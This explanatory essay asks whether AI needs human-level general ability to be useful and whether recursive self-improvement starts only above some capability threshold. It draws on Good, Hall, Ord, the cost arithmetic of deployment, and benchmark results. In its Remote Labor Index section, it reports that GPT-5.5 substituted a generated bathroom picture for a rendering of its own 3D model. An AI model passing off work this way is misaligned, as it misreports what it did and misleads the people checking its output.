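# Whether useful AI needs human-level general ability, and whether self-improvement has a capability threshold

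## The two questions and the words they depend on

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is a computer system that matches people across the range of mental work. Researchers have aimed at it since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where the modern field began. Two beliefs about it often go together. One is that AI is worth little until it reaches that level, because a machine that falls short of people in some important respect will need so much help that an employer might as well hire a person. The other is that AI that reaches that level will start to improve itself, with each version building a better one, too fast for anyone to follow.

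How capable, and how broadly capable, must an AI system be before it can do a large amount of useful work? Is there a level of capability at which AI starts to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and if so, what is that level?

Answering one question does not settle the other. If usefulness comes early and runaway improvement late, AI would do much of the world's work for years while its own progress still depended on human researchers. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall held a view of this kind in 2007, with the runaway starting only at the level of a whole community of research scientists. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes a future that would fit this pattern, which it calls "cognitive industrialization". It assumes that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls fourfold every year. A job that costs $1 billion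 today would then cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, so work that today's best systems do only at great expense would become an ordinary commodity, even without further breakthroughs at the frontier. The scenario needs AI research to continue, because part of the assumed fall in cost comes from better algorithms, but it does not need that research to accelerate.

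The AI company Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). One possible future it describes is that AI progress stalls. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, but it would expect major changes in the world even if models stayed at their mid-2026 level.

AI could also speed up its own development before it has much effect on the wider economy. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, which is a small part of paid work. A system could become very good at this research and still be unable to run a hospital ward or manage a building site. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this order of events, an intelligence explosion and then an industrial one, as the standard narrative. The post responds to Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who argue in Epoch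 AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that most of the economic gain will come from automating ordinary jobs outside research. A system that good at AI research would already be useful to the laboratory that runs it, so it counts as "useless" only if "useful" means useful across the economy.

### Good's argument

Both beliefs have roots in a paper of 1965 by the British mathematician I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Its central argument takes up only a few lines:

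1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. The better machines could do the same again, and so on. Good leaves this repetition implicit, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.
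5. An "intelligence explosion" follows and leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine is then the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good's argument relies only on the machine's skill at designing machines, but the definition requires it to far surpass every human in every intellectual activity. Good gives no reason for requiring this much. That doesn't make the argument invalid, since it only has to show that such a machine would be enough to start an explosion, but something less might also be enough. A machine that designed excellent machines but wrote bad poetry might do, or ten thousand copies of a machine about as good as an average engineer. On the other hand, large teams design computers, so a machine somewhat better than the best individual designer might still be weaker than the organization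 it has to outdo. Good never argued that the loop cannot start until a machine far surpasses every human, and the definition doesn't support that claim.

Good also assumes that the gains continue. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives a simple case where they would not. A program that rewrites other programs to make them faster could be applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain.

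The paper also shows how the question of usefulness became linked to the question of self-improvement. In August 1962, B. V. Bowden said on British television that a machine only as intelligent as a person was not worth building, because people already have a simpler way of producing human brains. Good partly agreed. He thought a machine of merely ordinary ability would be "uneconomical", but that it was fairly probable that double the money would produce ultraintelligence. On that view, human-level AI has almost no value of its own and matters mainly as a step towards ultraintelligence.

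The premise behind this was price. Good was imagining perhaps a hundred billion dollars to simulate a person's neurons at ten dollars each. AI turned out to be software, which anyone with the files and a suitable computer can copy, so the cost of the first machine no longer has to be paid again for the second. Nor did Good hold consistently to the idea that lesser machines are worthless. The same paper predicts that until ultraintelligence arrives the best intellectual work may come from people and machines in close partnership, and that by about 1980 the results would be good enough to attract large grants. (It also rates an ultraintelligent machine as more likely than not before the year 2000. That forecast failed, though the argument does not depend on the date.)

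### Recursive self-improvement

Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. Ord uses the term very broadly. It applies whether people still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether systems edit their own files or build an entirely new successor. It also applies whether the loop explodes, only multiplies the speed of progress by some amount, or fizzles out.

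Other writers define the term more strictly. Yampolskiy requires that the system get "better at getting better", so engineering a faster type of memory counts but buying more memory of the same type does not. Yampolskiy calls the improvement "indirect" when human scientists remain part of the loop, and doubts that today's version qualifies at all, since the scientists stay the same. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet".

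So the same laboratories are already running the loop by Ord's definition but have not built it by Anthropic's. Ord's broader definition is more convenient for asking about thresholds because it separates whether the loop exists from how fast it runs. An *intelligence explosion* is then a special case of the loop, in which progress keeps speeding up under its own power. Even solid evidence of the loop is not evidence of an explosion because, as the survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) observes, AI systems may become better at improving AI for a few generations without sustained acceleration.

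### What "human-level" can mean

Good compared the machine with the cleverest person alive. Most later definitions set a lower standard, though how much lower varies. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual technical name for human-level AI. One of the best known describes a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. They noted that this wording doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

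Their own scheme uses two separate scales. The first is breadth, which they call generality. A narrow system handles one task or a defined set of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *General ability* means this competence across many different tasks, including new ones. The second scale is performance, which ranks the system against people. Morris and colleagues gave the examples below in 2023.

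| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At or above the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, image generators | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
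| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

From the Competent level upwards, a machine is compared only with skilled adults, meaning those who have the skill the task requires. Its English prose, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's rating is a minimum, so a Competent AGI has to reach the median of skilled adults on *most* cognitive tasks but may be far better than that on some. The chatbots of September 2023 already wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall because they were still Emerging on most tasks, including mathematics.

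That verdict no longer holds. Genewein and colleagues list among AI's recent results a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. They still judge that current models, though superhuman in many respects, are not yet general enough to be AGI. They point out that the first AGI will therefore already be superhuman at many tasks. A machine that has just become "human-level" is thus unlikely to resemble an average person.

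Small changes in wording greatly change how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as "median human-level" on most cognitive tasks and equate this with Competent AGI, but Competent AGI requires matching the median *skilled* adult. The median human cannot translate Polish or read an X-ray at all, whereas the median skilled adult for those tasks is a working translator or radiologist. A machine that matched the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks would have a wider range than any person in history. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a definition by Hendrycks and colleagues that uses the well-educated adult instead. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues place at about the Virtuoso level, the top 1%.

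The scale for breadth is cruder than the scale for performance. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized Morris and colleagues for offering only two settings, narrow and general, and proposed five steps based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. Morris and colleagues had left open which tasks should count and what proportion a system must pass. They expected the proportion to be very high but short of 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too.

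The narrow column of the table matters as much as the general one for the question of usefulness. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins better than any scientist can. Biologists rely on it even though it can do nothing else and is nowhere near human-level AI. Self-improvement depends on how good a system is at AI research in particular, which a general rating does not measure. Two systems could both qualify as Competent AGI even if one did machine-learning research as well as a leading expert and the other only as well as an average practitioner.

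People also use IQ as a measure of machine ability. Yampolskiy, for example, suggests that IQ tests adapted to machines could approximate the intelligence that a self-improving system is supposed to gain. To produce IQ scores, publishers first give the test to a large sample of people, then compare each later test-taker's raw score with those of sample members of about the same age. They set the average at 100 and usually make 15 points equal to one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. About two-thirds of people therefore score between 85 and 115, and about 2% score above 130. The score gives a person's position relative to other people, not a quantity of intelligence. When publishers revise a test, they set the average back to 100, even though newer test-takers usually do better on the old version. Giving a machine an IQ score is difficult, partly because it has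 no age group to be compared with.

### Four things a threshold can measure

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability below which some stated effect does not occur and above which it does. For self-improvement the effect is progress that accelerates by itself. Writers on the subject have looked for the threshold in four different quantities:

- The ability of a single system, as with Good's ultraintelligent machine or a claim that the loop takes off at some particular IQ.
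- The share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines with a second requirement, that AI also become cheaper to run, fast enough, on the tasks it has already taken over.
- The returns to research effort, meaning the number of times AI research capacity doubles when the total effort spent on research doubles, with acceleration if the number is above one.
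- The observed pace of progress, meaning how much faster AI is improving than it did in some earlier period.

These can give different answers about the same laboratory. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a condition based on the returns to research. The loop amplifies itself when each improvement helps later research by more than the growing difficulty of finding the next one slows it. In Burtsev's model, this need not happen at any particular level of ability. Two companies could have equally capable systems and only one of them meet the condition, because it gets more of what its AI produces into its next model. The pace of progress is also an unreliable guide to whether a loop is amplifying. More chips and staff can produce rapid progress in a loop that is not amplifying, and a loop that has just begun to amplify may look like ordinary progress for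 some time.

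## What deployed systems show about usefulness below human level

Bowden thought in 1962 that a machine as intelligent as a person was not worth building. If he was right, a worse machine seems even less worthwhile, unless it costs so little that an employer can afford its failures.

### When a worse worker is worth using

Suppose a person does a task for $100. An AI attempt costs $5, and paying someone to check the result costs $15. If the attempt fails, the person does the task. The employer always pays $20 and pays another $100 only when the AI fails, so at a success rate of *p* the expected cost is 20 + 100 × (1 − *p*) dollars. This is less than $100 whenever *p* is above 20%. An AI that fails three times out of four still saves an average of $5 a task, and one that succeeds 80% of the time lowers the average cost to $40.

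Checking costs more than the AI attempt here. Cutting the cost of the attempt to a tenth would lower the break-even success rate only from 20% to 15.5%, while free checking would lower it to 5%.

Now suppose the check misses 10% of failures instead of catching them all. At 80% success, 20 of every 100 tasks fail. The person redoes 18 of those, and two go out with mistakes. If a missed mistake costs $1,000, the expected cost per task is $20 + $18 + $20, or $58, and the AI is still cheaper than the person. If a missed mistake costs $10,000, the expected cost is $20 + $18 + $200, or $238, and the employer should have used the person.

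| Cost of a missed mistake | Expected cost per task at 80% success | Success rate at which AI beats the person |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes missed | $40 | above 20% |
| $1,000 | $58 | above 58% |
| $10,000 | $238 | above 93% |
| $100,000 | $2,038 | above 99% |

A quite unreliable AI is good enough when mistakes cost little, but it has to be right nearly every time when they are expensive, however little it costs to run. The table assumes that people never make mistakes, which makes the human route look cheaper than it is. If the person also makes an unnoticed mistake in 2% of tasks, and each mistake costs $10,000, the human route costs $300 and the AI route $274.

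The same arithmetic applies to a choice between two AI models. On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, which anyone can download and run. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Ergo saves 90% of the price of an Opus attempt but fails 20 more tasks per hundred, so choosing it saves money only if a failure costs less than 4.5 Opus attempts. If a person has to redo the work, a failure will usually cost far more than that. If a program can test the code automatically, a company can try Ergo first and send only the failures to the stronger model.

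Some work does not need the stronger model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models on sale, is already not worth its price for many tasks.

### Driverless cars

Nobody checks a driverless car's decisions before it acts on them, and a mistake can kill someone. Driving therefore belongs at the bottom of the table, where the machine must be at least about as reliable as a person. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune reported the figure in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). The cars were then giving more than half a million rides a week.

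All of those rides were on city streets. On November 11, California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

Most licensed drivers know what a row of patrol cars across the lanes means. Waymo's cars are better than people at avoiding injuries but worse at understanding some unusual scenes, and no single rating of their driving ability would predict both. The suspension also illustrates a risk that the break-even example leaves out. Because Waymo's cars share their software, a few bad decisions can take the whole fleet out of service, whereas one person's misjudgment is no reason to take every driver off the freeway. Waymo can still sell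 rides because it can limit the cars to roads they handle well.

### Software development

Estimates of how AI affects programmers' productivity range from a loss to a doubling. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the earlier findings: programmers in controlled experiments finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower, and Microsoft engineers submitted about 40% more code changes in the weeks when they used AI most.

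Their own study covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests (accepted changes to a program's code) within twelve months. Output per engineer had nearly doubled by the tenth month.

He and colleagues attribute only part of that to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had not changed. By this measure, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase, and the added changes were larger than before, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's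 label for AI-written code. Junior and senior staff had similar gains, but there was almost no gain in the company's older code.

The extra work fell on reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated review overtook human review, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers did not later undo a larger share of changes, which is reassuring about mistakes that surface quickly. But code that is hard to maintain can take years to cause trouble, and the study ends in April 2026. The company was also keen on AI and put no limit on its developers' use of it, so He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound, not as typical of the industry.

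Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). These figures would fit a process in which coding is about 36% of the work behind a release and everything else takes as long as before. Speeding up that 36% by a factor of 2.8 would shorten the whole job by 23%, leaving time for 30% more releases. This calculation is rough because 180% is the top of the range. A 30% gain is large for a tool that cannot do the whole job, but it is only a sixth of the increase in coding activity.

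### Two tests against paid professionals

Two benchmarks compare finished AI work with that of paid professionals. The first, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a hospital supplier's client. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compare the unlabeled human and AI work and pick the better one or call a tie.

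In late 2025 the best model won or tied on 47.6% of the 220 GDPval tasks that the experts graded. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the top score had reached 74% by February 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave 84.9% for that model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives only a rating on a variant of the test that ranks models against each other. The best GPT-5.6 model is rated 254 points above GPT-5.5, which on the usual scale for such ratings means it should win about four out of five comparisons between them. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the September announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score.

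The second benchmark, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contains 240 projects that people had completed for pay. The projects cover fields such as 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis, and most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The freelancers spent an average of 29 hours on a project and charged an average of $633, although half the projects cost $200 or less. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

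The best AI agent of October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the rate was 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85% of the tasks in GDPval but only 6% of the freelance projects in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Much of the gap probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval mostly asks for documents and spreadsheets, while the freelance projects call for drawings, models, animations and sound, which current AI is weaker at. The AI's success rate on the freelance projects does not fall as the time a person needed goes up, so length does not explain the gap. *RLI* also sorted the failures of the first models tested and found that 46% involved amateurish quality and 36% involved incomplete work, such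 as a truncated video. The successes were mostly in sound effects, logos, report writing and data retrieval.

By the break-even rule, a 15.8% success rate means that trying Fable 5 first on a $633 project saves $100 on average, before the cost of the AI and of checking its work. This assumes that successes are spread evenly over cheap and expensive projects. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, so a client who tried it on everything and spent the full allowance would lose money. The client might save money by using it only for sound effects and logos.

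Having another AI check the work does not solve the problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human judges' acceptance rate on older models' projects. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. The judge must therefore have accepted at least 12% of the failures, not much worse than the 10% in the example above. But because nearly all the projects were failures, at least 65% of those it accepted were bad. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering it from its own crude 3D model, which a judge could notice only by opening the model.

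Results are much better where tasks are short and clearly defined. For *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) gave 12 licensed junior accountants simplified versions of tasks from a benchmark made by Mercor, Barton's employer. The accountants averaged about 37%, and most attempts took from half an hour to three hours. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right, each in under ten minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the average accountant.

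### Learning on the job and covering the whole role

Barton contrasts this result with US economic statistics, in which AI seems to have added little, if anything, to productivity growth. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered one explanation in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025). He argued that employees are valuable mainly because they learn over months, picking up context, noticing their own mistakes and finding small improvements. A model that starts each session afresh cannot do this, and a longer list of instructions is a poor substitute. Patel compares relying on such instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and leaving written notes for the next one. On this view, if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared.

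Erdil and Barnett, who expect most of AI's economic value to come from broad automation, stress that a single job involves many different tasks. Even research takes much more than reasoning, including working with equipment and coordinating with other people, so an AI that can do only the reasoning can't replace a researcher.

The benchmarks' design gives this argument some support. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge or on talking to people, and put all the necessary context in the instructions. When they supplied less context, the models did worse. The freelance index likewise excludes work that involves dealing with the client. Both tests cover the part of a job that is easiest to hand over. Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores would mean a change in how people work rather than the automation of whole professions. Workers would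 spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers now do.

In one example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. The AI agent correctly answers that either date qualifies for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it doesn't mention that she will lose the break if the sale is delayed past about the end of August 2027. An accountant should mention that deadline without being asked, but a reviewer who only compares the answer with the question will find nothing wrong.

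These are reasons why AI does not replace a worker, but a tool can be very valuable without doing that. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote most of the code while the developers did the learning on the job, and output kept rising as they gained experience with AI. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson favor this kind of arrangement. MIT Sloan's *What is machine usefulness?* explains that they want AI developers to aim for machines that extend what workers can do and to stop measuring progress by whether machines outperform workers.

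Partial ability can also change a market. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). In the job categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Education, work history and client ratings together became about 8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. In the last months of that period, the best AI agent could complete about 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The index leans towards multimedia work, where language models are weak, so its projects differ somewhat from the jobs most exposed to those models. Still, clients evidently changed whom they hired and what they paid for before AI could do a freelancer's whole job.

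### Famous theorems and voting rules

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A month earlier, the same companies' chatbots were giving American voters wrong information. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, including one in ten of ChatGPT's and one in three of Claude's. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit behind the test says it got similar results on the ordinary website.

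Different models may have produced the proofs and the voting answers, but single models are uneven too. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but 18.1% on AutomationBench, which tests the use of software tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol's successor scored 98% on the same level of FrontierMath and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer.

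Proving a theorem is much harder for people than looking up a registration deadline, but a proof is much easier to check. The companies released their proofs in a form that Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, can check step by step with little effort and almost no chance of accepting an error. With a check like that, a system that fails 99 times out of 100 can still be worth running. Voters have no such check on a chatbot's answers. Rules differ between states and change from one election to the next, and a voter who confirms an answer with the election office could have asked the office in the first place. Accuracy of 90%, which would be superb on open problems in mathematics, is therefore poor for questions about polling places.

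### Is "human-level" the wrong threshold?

Each large effect of AI arguably depends on particular abilities, and matching humans at everything is only a rough proxy for having them. Many people nonetheless treat that match as the point when the large effects begin. Because AI's abilities improve at different rates, a system that gains the last ability an effect requires will already be far ahead of people in several others and still behind in many that the effect does not need.

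Strengths can also make up for weaknesses. The first chess programs to beat the world's best players probably had worse intuition about a position than their opponents, but they could examine far more moves. Go programs later beat top professionals despite a blind spot that intermediate players could exploit once they knew about it. Before those games, most people would have guessed that a Go champion could not have such a weakness. For some effects, human ability hardly matters. People give animals moral consideration, for example, without considering whether they could do a human job.

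AI can plainly be useful for single tasks without human-level general ability. AlphaFold and Claude's bookkeeping are useful, and neither depends on an AI that can do everything people do. Across a whole job or economy, the tasks that AI cannot do limit the overall gain. If AI does half of a job instantly and a person does the other half at the old speed, output can at most double. If AI does 90%, output can rise tenfold, and the limit disappears only at 100%. Large gains can therefore come well before AI can do every task, but unlimited gains cannot, so "human-level" is closer to the right threshold for unlimited gains.

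That calculation assumes the job stays the same, and employers can change it. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* compares general AI with the word processor. Typing and retyping once occupied a large specialized workforce. Word processors never did everything a secretary of the 1960s did, but they did enough to change the secretary's job. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect a similarly uneven effect from AI, with the first trillion dollars of revenue concentrated in a few sectors where the best models pay for themselves. On the benchmark they built from tasks in such fields, the best model scores 12%.

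Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, criticizes the threshold in OpenAI's charter, which is based on economically valuable work. Togelius argues that once machines do some kind of work well, that work becomes less valuable and people find something else to do, as most did after leaving farming. The threshold would then keep moving away as AI approached it. This is a serious problem for the definition, but it hardly affects whether AI is useful, since food remained just as useful after machines made it cheap.

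Matching human ability is also not always enough to make a machine useful. A machine that does a job as well as a skilled worker but costs ten times the wage would be a major scientific achievement, but it would not be worth using in the worker's place. Good expected roughly this of the first such machine.

Human-level ability matters most to an employer who wants to hand over an entire role but cannot list its tasks in advance, because the AI then has to handle whatever comes up, such as a tax deadline that a client did not ask about. If the employer can list the tasks, the AI needs to be good only at those, and people can deal with the exceptions.

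## Arguments that self-improvement begins only above ordinary human ability

Nobody can list all the tasks of a research job in advance, because research involves discovering steps that nobody yet knows. An AI could therefore be good at many ordinary jobs and still be unable to design its successor. Hall (2007) argued in *Self-improving AI* that this gap is real and that runaway improvement needs a community of machines at the level of research scientists.

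Hall started from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to program a child's mind and educate it, rather than write an adult mind by hand, which Turing estimated would take about sixty programmers fifty years. AI researchers tried for decades to build a program that could learn in this open-ended way, but every attempt stalled. Many of them concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit, and called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall accepted that every such program so far had failed, but asked whether all possible programs of this kind must fail.

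### What Hall means by universality

Some very simple computers, called universal, can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Better parts make them faster but don't let them compute anything new. Hall asks whether learning has a similar threshold, a level of capability "at which a program can improve itself without limit", and calls this *universality*.

Self-improvement requires more than the ability to build an equal. If people eventually create an AI exactly as intelligent as themselves, that AI could do the same, and so could each successor, forever, without any of them making something more intelligent. So human-level AI may be possible even if human intelligence is not universal.

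Hall also separates universality from speed. Running faster would let a mind with limited abilities reach its limit sooner, but would not raise that limit. Hall expected that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program would run a thousand times as fast on hardware of the same price. It could read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. This assumes that computers double in speed every year. If they doubled every two years, the gain would be 32-fold.

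The comparison with computers may be misleading, because being able to carry out any computation is a much weaker property than being able to learn anything. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagines a patient, immortal person who cannot understand linear algebra but who simulates, by hand on an endless paper tape, a brilliant mathematician who can. That person would be acting as a universal computer but still would not understand linear algebra.

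### The case against a universal level

Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, and cats house-train their kittens, but each species has a limit on the ideas it can form. Chimpanzees will never build a chimpanzee-level AI. People may also have a limit, just a higher one. Children learn language in a burst that ends, and no adult has ever kept improving themselves faster and faster. Since nobody can point to a mind without a limit, anyone who believes in one has to explain how it would work.

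The history of AI up to 2007 supported the same conclusion. Some programs could learn from experience, but only within a field their designers had chosen. More general programs improved only when someone programmed them further. Hall thought Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko had come closest to open-ended learning, but they too stopped producing new ideas after a promising start.

A more theoretical objection concerns *inductive bias*, the assumptions that let a learner go beyond the examples it has seen. A child who hears "cats" and "dogs" and then says "cows" has assumed that plurals follow a pattern. The assumption makes learning fast, but it also produces "mouses". Stronger assumptions speed up learning where they are right, but they make mistakes harder to correct where they are wrong. On this argument, a truly general learner would be too slow to be useful, so any useful learner must be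 narrow.

Hall replies that the evidence from animals and old programs all comes from below the threshold. That is fair, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because Hall can say that any system that stops improving had not yet reached the threshold.

### The case for one

Evolution is also a search, and it kept producing more complex organisms even though each new structure multiplies the number of possible next changes, most of them useless. By the logic of AM's failure, a blind search would have stalled at single-celled life. Hall infers that evolution has some way of narrowing the search as organisms grow more complex, which programmers might be able to copy, but doesn't say what it is.

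Ray Solomonoff described an ideal mathematical method of prediction that can find any regularity in any string of symbols. Computers can only approximate it, but Hall sees no fixed limit to how good the approximations can get. This rules out one kind of proof that continued improvement is impossible, though each improvement might still require far more computing than the last.

Hall's main evidence that humans have crossed a threshold is their success compared with chimpanzees and Neanderthals. There are about 100,000 chimpanzees in the world, and about that many humans are born every eight hours. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, yet their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years, and they disappeared within 6,000 years of modern humans' arrival in Europe. Hall thinks only a difference in kind can explain a gap this large, and proposes that the difference is a general,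 unlimited ability to learn.

Hall finds the argument from the scientific community the most convincing. A single scientist has a slow memory, grows old and dies, and may spend a whole career on a mistaken assumption. A community can overcome these limits. Its members start from different assumptions, and eventually someone tries one that fits, as Alfred Wegener did with continental drift. Science has even replaced intuitions that everyone shares, such as the belief that the ground stands still. This also answers the objection about inductive bias, because a community can search through biases even when its individual members can't change their own. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build many and organize them into a similar community.

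Crossing the threshold would make unlimited improvement possible, but improvement would not necessarily keep getting faster. On Hall's account, science is already a universal learner, and it has taken centuries to get this far. The machines' pace would depend on how fast they think, how quickly they can run experiments and how hard the remaining problems are.

### IQ 100, 140 and 200

Hall suggests that the average person may be just below the universal level. Hall writes that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, which agrees with the fact that roughly 1% of people become scientists or engineers. The agreement is loose, since only about 0.4% of people score 140 or more on the usual scale and the top 1% starts at about 135. The comparison also assumes that the number of scientists and engineers outside the top 1% is roughly equal to the number of people inside it who do other work.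 Hall acknowledges that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate, only skills that go with it. It is also unclear whether such a score means anything for a machine.

In the paper's best-known sentence, Hall asks whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might "simply get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself in an exponential takeoff. These figures rest on the common belief that people like Newton and Einstein saw things that ordinary people could not have seen in any amount of time. No experiment or calculation supports the figures.

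Hall argued that unlimited feedback could begin only once many AIs had risen from human level to the level of research scientists. A community was needed because even a very intelligent machine might become set in its ways. Hall expected this requirement to make any takeoff slower than others feared. Hall also expected a slower takeoff for practical reasons, because the hardware was scarce, early versions would be full of bugs, and the first human-level AIs would probably be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers.

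The paper gives two different answers about where the threshold falls. Hall argues that the universal level comes down to the "mere" human level, since a group of human-level machines could do what the scientific community does, though this requires the machines to be research scientists. Likewise, if unlimited learning explains why humans outdid chimpanzees and Neanderthals, humans in general should have it, not just the top 1%.

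### From hypohuman to hyperhuman

In a chapter of the 2007 book *Beyond AI*, Hall, in *Kinds of Minds*, replaces the single line with a series of stages.

| Stage | Ability | What Hall expects |
|---|---|---|
| Hypohuman | Below human | Works under human control. Most AI of 2007 belonged here. |
| Diahuman | Crossing the human range, ahead in some skills and behind in others | Does valuable work and comes to decide for itself what to learn, but changes human life little unless it becomes very cheap. |
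| Epihuman | About a thousand very bright people working on one project | Can replace a fairly large company or a research field. Improves itself about as fast as the whole field was improving AI. |
| Hyperhuman | A thousand epihuman AIs tightly joined | Outperforms the scientific community and soon improves itself much faster than people could. |

AI can do useful work well before it reaches the top of the human range. It can improve itself at the pace people already manage once it reaches the epihuman stage, just above ordinary human ability. Faster self-improvement comes later and requires the equivalent of about a million very bright people, which is far more than a single machine with an IQ of 140.

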